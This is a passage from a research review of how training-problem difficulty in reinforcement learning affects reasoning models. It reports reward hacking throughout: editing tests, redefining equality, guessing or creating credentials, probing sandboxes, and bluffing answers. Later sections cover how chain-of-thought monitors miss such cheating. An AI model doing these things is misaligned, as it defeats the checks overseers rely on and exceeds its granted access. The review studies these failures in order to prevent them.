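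Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked easy and hard questions separately, counting a question as hard if the untrained model had failed it in all 64 attempts. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily in both groups, but on hard questions it rose more slowly than accuracy did. After 180 steps, the model answered most easy questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses to them still contained errors in reasoning.

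Ding and colleagues saw less progress. When they trained a 7B model, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct rollouts that were flawed stayed at around 30%. The two experiments used different models and judges, and the judge can greatly affect the result. Ding and colleagues found that many models, when used as judges, count trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction, as errors.

A flaw matters most to an auditor when the written steps did not produce the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4B model trained with rewards for correct answers. In one problem, the model has to find two functions that satisfy an equation. It tries two pairs that fail, then writes down the correct pair with no derivation, checks it for n = 1 and declares it the only solution. Mang and colleagues call such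 a jump a "miracle step" and found 21 among 131 flaws they classified by hand. Many of the others were milder, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero.

To find out where the answers came from, they had the model answer without writing any working and checked its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers, although they did not test this directly. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem on the 2024 AIME, the model reached the correct answer at least once on 57.9% of problems, but did so with sound reasoning on only 26.7%.

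Rewarding the reasoning itself helps, but it can also teach a model to leave out steps. Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a model that scores each solution against criteria written for that problem. This raised the 26.7% figure to 62.6% and reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and also judged the results, which could have favoured the new model, but human checks found no such bias. Ding and colleagues reduced the reward for flawed positives instead of removing it, because flawed solutions seemed to help the model early in training. In another experiment, they rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error. The model learned to write down only the steps it was confident about, which would leave an auditor with less to check.

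### Experiments where hard problems help most

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which problems to train on. They assumed that a developer could afford to use only a tenth of the available problems and compared four ways of choosing that tenth. To rank the problems, they sampled 5 solutions per problem for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 10 per problem for a task of tracking objects as people swap them. They trained every model with GRPO for the same number of steps. The table shows the accuracy gains in percentage points.

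| Task and model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Object swaps, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Object swaps, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
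| Object swaps, Phi-4 (14B) | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems gave the best result in every row. Its lead over training on the easiest tenth is often large, but on GSM8K it beat a random selection by only one to five points. The larger leads on the object task come from training on about 12 problems. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the model trained on hard problems improved on the first half of AIME 2025, but it improved by just one question out of 15.

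Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define "hard". Pikus and colleagues use the word for the lowest-ranked tenth of a fairly easy dataset. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, those problems produced both right and wrong rollouts in 34% of training steps, compared with 4% for the easiest tenth. Many of them would therefore have counted as medium in the sample-difficulty study, where a hard problem is one the model failed in all eight attempts. Both results fit the idea that models learn most from problems they sometimes solve.

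The length of training also matters. Pikus and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps on a small set, long enough for a model to master the easy problems and stop learning from them. The 1.5B model in the sample-difficulty study trained for 58 steps of 128 problems each, roughly one pass through the full dataset. That may be too short for a model to benefit from hard problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models can learn to solve problems they initially never solve, but that the improvement comes suddenly and can take hundreds or thousands of steps per problem. In a large mixed dataset, each hard problem comes up too rarely for this to happen.

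The best mix of easy and hard problems can also depend on what a developer wants the model to learn. *POPE* (2026) measured success on the hard training problems. Adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones sped up progress at first, but the model ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on them alone. The mix that produces the best average score may therefore not be the best for extending what a model can do.

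Qwen3-14B gained 39 points on GSM8K, so it must have started at 61% or below, whereas the smaller 4B model that Bounhar and colleagues trained scored 89% on the related GSM-Plus before any further training. This low starting score suggests that some of the improvement may have come from learning to present answers in the form the checker expected. If so, the hardest tenth would contain many problems that the model had failed because of answer format, which could explain why training on it helped so much.

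Small models seem to benefit less from hard problems. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on MATH with and without its two hardest levels, as labelled by humans. Leaving those levels out raised accuracy from 18.7% to 21.5% for the smallest model and from 36.6% to 38.4% for the middle one, and made almost no difference for the largest. It even raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on the hardest test problems, from 12.5% to 14.9%. Training on a random subset of the same size gave worse results than training on the full dataset, so the smaller amount of data does not explain the gain. Yadav and colleagues expect the pattern to reverse in models above 70 billion parameters, but did not test any.

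A model's size probably matters because it affects what the model already knows. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied how many difficult problems a model saw before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning helped most when the model had seen some difficult problems but had not mastered them, with gains of more than 22 percentage points on the hardest tasks.

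Some researchers would give rare successes even more influence. *XRPO* (2025) gives extra weight to correct solutions that the model was unlikely to produce, arguing that they carry the strongest learning signal. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* examined 50 MATH problems that a 4B model had solved once in eight attempts. For 24 of them, the true pass rate was probably below one in eight, so the correct solutions had received too little credit. But correct answers to rarely solved problems are also the most likely to rest on flawed reasoning. Extra weight would therefore reinforce lucky guesses along with new methods, unless training used something other than the final answer to tell them apart.

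## Impossible and unanswerable problems: cheating, bluffing and admitting failure

Some training problems have no honest solution. A question may lack a number needed to answer it, a test may check for the wrong output, or a task may require a password that nobody supplied. On these problems, a model can earn a reward only by cheating or by guessing what the verifier will accept.

### Why guessing beats admitting failure

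Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but its guesses match the answer key 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts, guessing earns about 50 rewards, while writing "I cannot solve this" earns none, because the verifier rewards only answers that match the key.

If eight rollouts in a GRPO group of 16 guess and the other eight admit failure, every guess is wrong in about 66% of such groups, and those groups provide no training signal. If one guess is right, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 rollouts get −0.26 each. The eight guesses then gain 2.07 in total, although seven of them were wrong, and the eight admissions lose 2.07. The admissions never get a positive advantage, however many guesses are right.

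When a coding task is difficult but solvable, both honest solutions and cheats can earn reward, but when the tests contradict the instructions, every rewarded rollout is a cheat. The model learns nothing from such a task until it finds its first exploit.

Difficulty filters don't protect against cheating, because pass rates count successful cheats as correct answers. A filter that drops tasks when every rollout fails will discard an impossible task at first, but keep it once one rollout in 16 cheats successfully. If half the rollouts do so, the task's pass rate is 0.5, which makes it appear ideal for training.

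### Coding tasks with contradictory tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses impossible tasks to measure cheating in finished models. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which asks models to fix bugs in real software projects. A language model altered the tests to contradict the written task. In one example, a function should count certain integers, and the correct count is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The model is instructed to follow the written description and to stop if the tests are wrong, so passing the altered tests counts as cheating, as in OpenAI's impossible coding tasks.

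GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with an added test that contradicted an existing one. It cheated on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered value. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote special cases for them or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

The gap between the two benchmarks doesn't show that harder tasks cause more cheating, because the SWE-bench tasks also involved more files and tools. Every task in both sets was also impossible, so there were no easier tasks for comparison.

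The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often the models cheated. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain the fault. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt asked the model to pass all the tests, so some of this cheating may reflect a reasonable reading of the request. But both models still cheated more than 85% of the time under a prompt that left that phrase out.

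Cheating also fell when models could end a run by flagging a faulty task for human attention. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The models had no further training, so GPT-5 and o3 could evidently already recognise many of the faults.

Unreported cheating is harder to catch in complex work. Monitoring models detected 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the reasoning trace. In many of these rationales, the model presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

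### Impossible tasks in 2026 evaluations

Developers now run similar tests before releasing models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt included a warning not to cheat. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time with a neutral prompt and 3.8% with the warning. Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time with the neutral prompt and 31.6% with the warning, so telling a model not to cheat does not reliably reduce cheating.

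OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, where a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string. The testers planted a second string that was easier to reach but outside the assignment, in the surrounding test equipment. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted string in 55.4% of runs. (OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test.) Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

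Astra did not show the same restraint everywhere. When an access error or policy restriction blocked it in simulated office work, it looked for a way around in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training, but it also changed much else between the two models, so it is unclear from the comparison which change helped.

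Models also bluff when a task offers nothing to hack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. *Why do models task game* finds that models that cheat more as agents also invent plausible answers to impossible questions more often, such as how to use a command-line tool that does not exist. It treats this correlation as weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff, since developers' priorities could explain both behaviors.

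### Shortcuts on harder puzzles

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, varied difficulty directly with 1,000 logic puzzles at 20 levels of complexity. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model must write a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple verifier also accepts the shortcut described earlier, a list of labels in place of a rule. To detect such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and checked whether the answer still worked, as a real rule would.

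The models took 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. About three-quarters of these came from one small model, GPT-5 nano. The totals also depend on both how often a model fails to find a real rule and how often it takes a shortcut when it fails. Dividing a model's shortcuts by the number of puzzles it did not solve honestly gives the second rate. The table compares levels 11–15 with levels 16–20, which have 250 puzzles each.

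| Model | Solved honestly (%) | Shortcuts | Shortcuts per 100 unsolved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12 → 3 | 147 → 184 | 67 → 76 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 74 → 44 | 23 → 59 | 35 → 42 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 50 → 23 | 14 → 18 | 11 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 77 → 50 | 3 → 1 | 5 → 1 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 11 → 2 | 3 → 7 | 1 → 3 |

GPT-5 mini at high effort took more than twice as many shortcuts on the harder puzzles as on the easier ones, but the share of unsolved puzzles on which it took a shortcut rose only from 35% to 42%. Harder puzzles seem to produce more shortcuts mainly because models fail on them more often. How often they take a shortcut after failing varies far more between models than between these two levels of difficulty.

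Failure alone is not enough to cause shortcuts. GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort solved 8% of the hardest puzzles and OLMo-3 32B solved 2%, but neither took any shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had a longer run of reinforcement learning in the same setup as OLMo-3, took 13 shortcuts across all levels. Models without RLVR took none, although Helff and colleagues had to presume how the closed models were trained.

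Some of the shortcuts would also mislead a casual reader. GPT-5 wrote one answer in the form of a general rule, but its conditions were just the names of individual cars.

To test the cause, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice on these puzzles, changing only the verifier. With the simple verifier, the reward began to exceed the model's actual rule-finding performance after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With a verifier that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero, so an exploitable verifier was enough to teach the shortcut. The experiment did not vary the difficulty of the training puzzles, so it doesn't show whether easier puzzles would have prevented the shortcut.

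### Impossible tasks that entered training by accident

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that a small fraction of the model's computer-use training tasks opened on a login screen but unintentionally gave it no credentials. Training rewarded rollouts in which the model guessed common ones, such as "admin" and "admin123". In more extreme cases, the model created new access keys to get past the login.

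Anthropic then built a test from computer environments that had not shown this fault in training. Every production Claude model it tested tried to guess credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 took more serious measures in about 20% of runs. Anthropic concludes that the habit had spread beyond the faulty tasks. But all the models behaved this way, and there was no control model trained without the faulty tasks, so the test can't show how much of the habit those tasks caused.

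An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or had accessible hacks. Anthropic removed these environments from future runs until it could improve them, and added tasks that discourage hacking. Its earlier quality checks had missed the problems partly because they used older, less capable models that couldn't find some of the exploits. A task can therefore pass inspection and still be exploited later, when a stronger model trains on it.

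The checks on coding tasks worked better. In a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of its training episodes, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier Claude models. The models compared on shared environments tried to get answers from outside the task far more often, in roughly 20–28% of episodes. Anthropic also lists impossible tasks as a blind spot in its automated behavioural audit, because models sometimes look for weaknesses in their sandbox when a task can't be done inside it.

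### Adding unanswerable questions on purpose

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran a controlled experiment on the training mix in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to answer "I don't know" if it did not know. In ordinary training that answer never earned a reward, and the models largely stopped giving it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the other three refused 1% or fewer.

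The researchers then replaced some training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote by deleting a key fact, making it vague or adding a contradiction. Only "I don't know" earned a reward on these problems, and it still earned nothing on answerable ones. The table compares ordinary training with training on a mix containing 10% unanswerable problems.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems (%) | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions (%) | Accuracy, MATH-500 (%) | Accuracy, AMC 2023 (%) |
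|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 70 → 70 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 72 → 72 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 43 → 40 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 70 → 70 | 57 → 47 |

A 10% share made the three larger models refuse more often than they had before training, when even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused only 30% of the word problems. A 1% share had almost no effect. The smallest model's refusal rate barely changed at a 10% share but reached about 90% at 30%.

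Accuracy fell on some benchmarks, most of all on the AMC, which has only 40 problems. Mistaken refusals can't explain all of that loss, because the smallest model lost ten points there but barely learned to refuse. Accuracy fell further as the share of unanswerable problems rose. When half the problems were unanswerable rather than none, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from 55% to about 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to about 25% for the Llama model.

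Some loss is expected given the incentives. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable and a model can't tell which, refusing earns an average reward of 0.1 and answering earns 0.9 times the pass rate on answerable problems. Refusing is therefore better rewarded whenever the pass rate is below about 0.11. If 50% are unanswerable, refusing is better rewarded at any pass rate below 1, and such a model would refuse everything. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 45% of the answerable problems correctly at that share, so it must have learned to distinguish many of them.

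The evidence for factual questions is weaker. The factual test contains only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. The tests with answerable questions were all in mathematics or related subjects.

The training labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the rewritten problems and judged 87% of o3-mini's changes correct. Some of the faulty changes left the problem answerable, so training sometimes rewarded a model for refusing a question it could have solved.

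### Long reasoning about questions with no answer

Unanswerable questions can also make models overthink. For *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from 582 school mathematics questions and compared models' responses to the original and altered versions. DeepSeek-R1's average response grew from 1,226 tokens to 3,246, yet it pointed out the gap and declined to answer, or asked for the missing number, only 16.5% of the time. GPT-4o, which does not produce long reasoning, used about 200 tokens on both versions and abstained 46.9% of the time.

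These models date from 2025 or earlier, and even then the pattern had exceptions. When a premise was missing, the response length of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 rose from 348 to 838 tokens, but the model abstained on 55.7% of the questions, the highest rate in the comparison.

Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often noticed the missing premise early, but then reread the question, doubted their own judgement and tried to guess what the user had meant. Ordinary RLVR could encourage this, because a model gets no reward for saying that a question has no answer, but might get one for finding an interpretation that yields a number. Training by imitation can also pass the habit on, since models trained on other models' reasoning showed it too.

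These traces can be more useful to an auditor than the answers. If a model notes that a number is missing and then gives a definite answer anyway, a monitor can detect the bluff from the trace. Other bluffs are harder to detect. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a problem about consecutive integers no longer states where they start. The model trained in the ordinary way begins with "total 18 numbers" and calculates an answer of 37. Its trace includes the unsupported assumption but doesn't mark it as a guess.

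### Removing impossible tasks or rewarding honest reports

Removing broken tasks stops training from rewarding the particular cheats they allow. Developers can also look for faulty checks before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many odd or malformed answers to see which ones it wrongly accepts. This should expose, for example, a verifier that accepts printed output as proof of a correct program. Anthropic's experience suggests that developers would need to repeat such checks with each stronger model.

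Removing unanswerable problems does little to teach a model to admit failure, however. Refusals nearly disappeared in the ordinary training runs by Shi and colleagues, even though those runs had no deliberately unanswerable problems. Difficult but answerable problems are enough to produce this effect, because training sometimes rewards a guess on them but never rewards admitting failure. Adding unanswerable problems, and rewarding models for saying they were unanswerable, reversed the effect in the three larger models. On this evidence, including such problems does more to make models honest about failure than removing them, but tasks with a check that a model can fool are better removed or repaired.

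No experiment has compared the two measures, and the evidence for rewarding admissions comes from mathematics questions and small models. A natural next step would be to reward admissions on coding tasks with contradictory tests. A model can pass such tests only by cheating, so a developer could give a full reward for reporting the contradiction and none for passing. The reward would then depend on what the model does, whereas penalising traces that mention cheating can teach a model to stop mentioning it.

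Giving partial credit for admitting failure on any problem, solvable or not, would be simpler but riskier. If a correct answer earns 1 and an admission earns 0.1, admitting failure earns more on average than a guess that is right 5% of the time, but also more than an honest attempt with an 8% chance of success. The model would then give up on problems it might have learned to solve. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with seven wrong answers and one admission, the admission gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get in its place. Rewarding admissions only on problems with no honest solution avoids this direct incentive to give up, if the developer has verified which problems those are.

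## How training difficulty changes what a monitor can detect

Accuracy scores don't show whether training on hard problems makes a model's reasoning harder to check. Xiong and colleagues tested this as part of a broader study of how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes monitorability. Other researchers had noticed that monitorability often rises early in training, although training doesn't reward it. Xiong and colleagues wanted to know when this "free gift" appears and what causes it.

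### Two small models and a set of misleading hints

The researchers started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, which both already wrote long reasoning. They used GRPO to train copies of each model on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 coding problems, 3,600 science questions or 5,000 instruction-following tasks, and on combinations of these. The main runs lasted 800 steps, with 128 problems per step, 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. The reward depended on the answer, with a small term for format, so a model earned no direct reward for disclosing its reasons.

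The main measure of monitorability was a set of hint tests, in which every hint pointed to a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a piece of code that appeared to be the grading program, or a claim that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. For open-ended mathematics, GPT-4o-mini wrote a wrong answer that a student might plausibly reach, and the hint presented it as, for example, an answer bought on the dark web.

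The monitor was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model. Its instructions specified that the model under test should explicitly mention the hint, so the g-mean² scores mostly reflect whether a trace does so. The monitor would probably miss subtler ways in which the hint had shaped a trace. When Xiong and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second monitor, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88 or above on four of five test sets, but only at 0.62 on the coding questions.

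### Easy, mixed and hard training problems

The difficulty experiment trained only the 1.5B model, and only on mathematics, for 400 steps. At 128 problems per step, that is about ten passes through a set of 5,000. A problem counted as easy if a model had solved it in 8 to 16 of 16 attempts and hard if it had solved it in 1 to 8, so neither set included problems that the model had never solved.

Xiong and colleagues' "medium" set is their default mathematics set, which they describe as mixed. It therefore contains both easy and hard problems, in proportions they do not report, rather than only problems with middling pass rates. The table calls this set "mixed" and also includes two runs that used it with higher token limits.

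| Training problems and token limit | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Mixed, 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Hard, 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Mixed, 6,144 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, 8,192 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Training only on hard problems gave by far the lowest average. Training on the mixed set scored almost as well as training on the easy one, so the result is evidence against using only hard problems, not against including some. The 0.03 gap between easy and mixed is too small to interpret, since Xiong and colleagues report one run of each kind and no error bars.

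More than half of the gap between mixed and hard comes from the mathematics tests. Without them, the averages are 0.37 for easy, 0.35 for mixed and 0.25 for hard. The mathematics score of 0.06 is far below the roughly 0.25 that a monitor would get by flagging half the traces at random. Most likely, the monitor flagged almost none of the answers that counted as affected by a hint.

### Did hard problems do harm, or just teach little?

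The hard-trained model also learned much less than the others. Its best average across the study's capability benchmarks was about 33%, against 40–41% for the other four versions. Xiong and colleagues describe the gains in monitorability from hard problems as "negligible", which implies that the model's score of 0.21 is close to its score before training. They don't report that earlier score with these results, so readers can't check whether this is right. If it is, training on hard problems left the traces about as informative as before, while training on the other problems made them more informative.

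Xiong and colleagues propose distribution sharpening as the explanation. As training reinforces a model's successful ways of answering, its outputs become less varied. This could make its reasoning more regular and easier for a monitor to follow. They suggest that the model succeeds too rarely on hard problems for this sharpening to occur.

They measured sharpening by entropy, the model's average uncertainty about each next token. Among checkpoints saved during training, those with lower entropy generally had higher g-mean² scores. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the correlation for the 1.5B model was about −0.82. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anything else that changes steadily during training would also correlate with entropy.

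The rare-success explanation also fits poorly with the definition of "hard". A group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success 64% of the time when the pass rate is 1 in 16, the bottom of the hard range, and almost always contains both successes and failures when the pass rate is 8 in 16. The easy set includes problems solved on all 16 attempts, which give GRPO no signal. If the pass rates were accurate for this model, the hard set should have provided plenty of reward to learn from.

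The counts may not have been accurate for the 1.5B model, because Xiong and colleagues took them from the statistics published with the Skywork dataset and didn't say which model made the attempts. Skywork's report describes attempts by models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and a problem that a 7B model solves a quarter of the time could be nearly impossible for a 1.5B model. The 4,096-token limit would have lowered the success rate further. *Concise Reasoning* reports that the same 1.5B model's correct answers to 2024 AIME problems averaged more than 7,000 tokens, so the limit would have cut off many correct solutions to hard problems, and they would have been scored as failures. The hard run may therefore have tested problems that were close to impossible within its token limit.

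A fairer comparison would match the models on accuracy, for instance by testing an early checkpoint from the mixed run that was no more capable than the hard-trained model. If that checkpoint were still easier to monitor, difficulty itself would be the more likely cause. Xiong and colleagues found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between capability and monitorability overall, which suggests that a model that learns little won't necessarily stay hard to monitor. But capability and monitorability did rise together on the 1.5B model's mathematics tests, where the hard-trained model did worst. Hard problems may also have taught the model to write filler, as the changes in its internal features in the sample-difficulty study suggest.

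### How the scoring could exaggerate the gap

Part of the difference may come from the measurement. A question counts towards g-mean² if the model gave the hinted answer more often with the hint than without it. Xiong and colleagues sampled four responses with the hint and either four or eight without it (their paper gives both numbers). With so few samples, many questions will qualify by chance.

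Suppose a model picks option B 20% of the time whether or not a hint points to it. B will still appear more often in the hinted sample for about a third of such questions. When the monitor correctly finds no influence in those traces, the question scores zero, because the formula counts the extra B answers as effects that the monitor missed. If 60 of 100 qualifying questions show real effects that the traces fully disclose, and the other 40 qualified by chance, the average score is 0.6 even though the monitor made no mistakes.

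Guan and colleagues found that this fault caused the false decline in OpenAI's sandbagging test. Their correction splits 30 samples per condition into two batches, which would be impractical with only four samples. Xiong and colleagues exclude a whole test set when hints change fewer than 5% of answers, but the remaining sets still contain questions that qualified by luck.

The error would be larger for models whose answers vary more between attempts, since a model that gives the same answer every time produces no lucky matches. Sharpening could therefore raise g-mean² without making any trace more informative. The error would affect the hard-trained model most, because it was less accurate and, according to the study, less sharpened. The wrong answers used as hints in the mathematics tests were also common student mistakes, which a weaker model might make without the hint. Lewis-Lim and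 colleagues' measure of faithfulness depended on consistency in a similar way.

The metric can also overstate how well a monitor performs. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, proved that the metric's true positive rate is an upper bound on how often the monitor catches answers that the hint caused, and they derived a matching lower bound. In the earlier example, where a hint raises the share of D answers from 25% to 85%, a monitor that flags half of the D answers gets a rate of 0.71. That figure assumes that the hint caused every flagged answer. If the monitor instead flagged all the D answers the model would have given anyway, it caught only 29% of the answers the hint caused.

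Training can raise a model's score under one bound and lower it under the other. In one comparison, Fu and colleagues trained a 4B model to describe the role of hints in its reasoning. On a set of logic questions, its score rose by 12.45 points under the upper bound and fell by 6.22 under the lower one. The range between the bounds widens as hints affect answers less, and Xiong and colleagues do not report how often the easy-, mixed- and hard-trained models followed the hints. The difference in averages, 0.36 against 0.21, is probably too large for these problems to explain fully, but they make its true size uncertain.

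### Mentioning the hint and depending on the reasoning

Xiong and colleagues raise a further doubt about their own metric. They examined attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text as it produces each token, and divided the text into the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. In the versions with higher g-mean² scores, the reasoning and the answer both drew more on the prompt, and the answer drew less on the reasoning.

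If monitorability rose because the reasoning had more influence on the answer, we would expect the opposite. Since the hints are part of the prompt, a model that attends closely to the prompt is more likely to mention them, which is what the monitor checks for. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which the model gets its answer from the prompt and writes reasoning that only appears to lead to it.

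They checked for this by changing the reasoning instead of the prompt. They took drafts written by the larger Qwen3-32B, altered the conclusion, and saw whether the model's final answer changed to match. On Qwen3-4B, this measure agreed well with g-mean² on most tasks. On the 1.5B model, the two measures agreed on competition mathematics, but their agreement varied on the general questions. The check is therefore least reassuring for the 1.5B model, which is the one used in the difficulty experiment.

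How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. A trace that mentions an outside suggestion can help an auditor find out whether the suggestion influenced a decision, even if the rest of the written reasoning played no part in it. But g-mean² from hint tests alone isn't enough to establish whether the written argument produced the answer.

### Instruction-following data and early gains

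The kind of training task affected monitorability at least as much as any realistic change in difficulty. Xiong and colleagues recorded the highest g-mean² that each model reached when trained with and without instruction-following tasks, which ask the model to satisfy requirements that a program can check.

| Training data | 1.5B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.420 | 0.542 |
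| Instruction following only | 0.388 | 0.603 |
| All four together | 0.500 | 0.633 |
| Mathematics, code and science first, then instruction following | 0.566 | 0.639 |

Mixing in instruction following raised the 1.5B model's peak by 0.08, and adding it afterwards raised the peak by 0.15. Switching from mixed to easy mathematics problems raised it by 0.03, and avoiding an all-hard set raised it by 0.15. The comparison is rough because the tests behind these averages are not identical. The last row also used 1,200 training steps instead of 800.

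Training on instruction-following data alone substantially lowered the 1.5B model's performance on other tasks, and its monitorability peaked below that of the model trained on the other three subjects. Models that were good at following instructions without this training were no easier to monitor, so the benefit seems to come from the training itself. Xiong and colleagues suggest that satisfying strict constraints teaches a model to align its reasoning with its output. A simpler possibility is that the model gets into the habit of checking its response against every sentence in the prompt, which in a hint test includes the hint.

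Most of the improvement in monitorability came early. Averaged over the two models on science, code and general questions, g-mean² rose by up to 0.15 in the first 300 steps of training on all four kinds of data and by another 0.09 in the next 500. With mathematics alone, it rose by 0.11 at first and then fell by 0.04. With science alone, it rose by 0.06 and then stayed level. Training the 4B model on science alone also reduced monitorability on coding questions and in the sandbagging test.

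The method of calculation exaggerates this contrast. The early figure uses the best result within the first 300 steps, and the late figure measures progress beyond it. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the early figure and lowers the late one. Still, monitorability in the mathematics runs declined after an early peak, so a developer who measures it only once, near the start, could overestimate how monitorable the finished model will be.

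### Longer limits in training, longer traces in use

Raising the token limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 lowered the average g-mean² from 0.36 to 0.29. The models trained with longer limits were slightly more capable than the default model, unlike the hard-trained one, so weak learning can't explain their lower scores. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a longer limit encourages diffuse or repetitive reasoning, which makes it harder for a monitor to find what matters.

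The decline is uneven across categories. More than half of the drop in the average comes from code, where the score fell from 0.47 to 0.30, while the score on general questions hardly changed. The whole code score comes from one set of 164 multiple-choice questions, and the two monitors agreed less on that set than on any other.

In apparent contrast, OpenAI found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor across 13 evaluations covering 24 task environments. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI's summary of *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes three kinds of evaluation. Some are hint tests or similar interventions. Others use problems with a limited number of valid solutions, listed by human experts, and test whether a monitor can identify the steps a model took. The rest test whether a monitor can predict something measurable about the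 outcome, such as whether the model hacked a coding test. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning was much more informative than reading only actions and final outputs.

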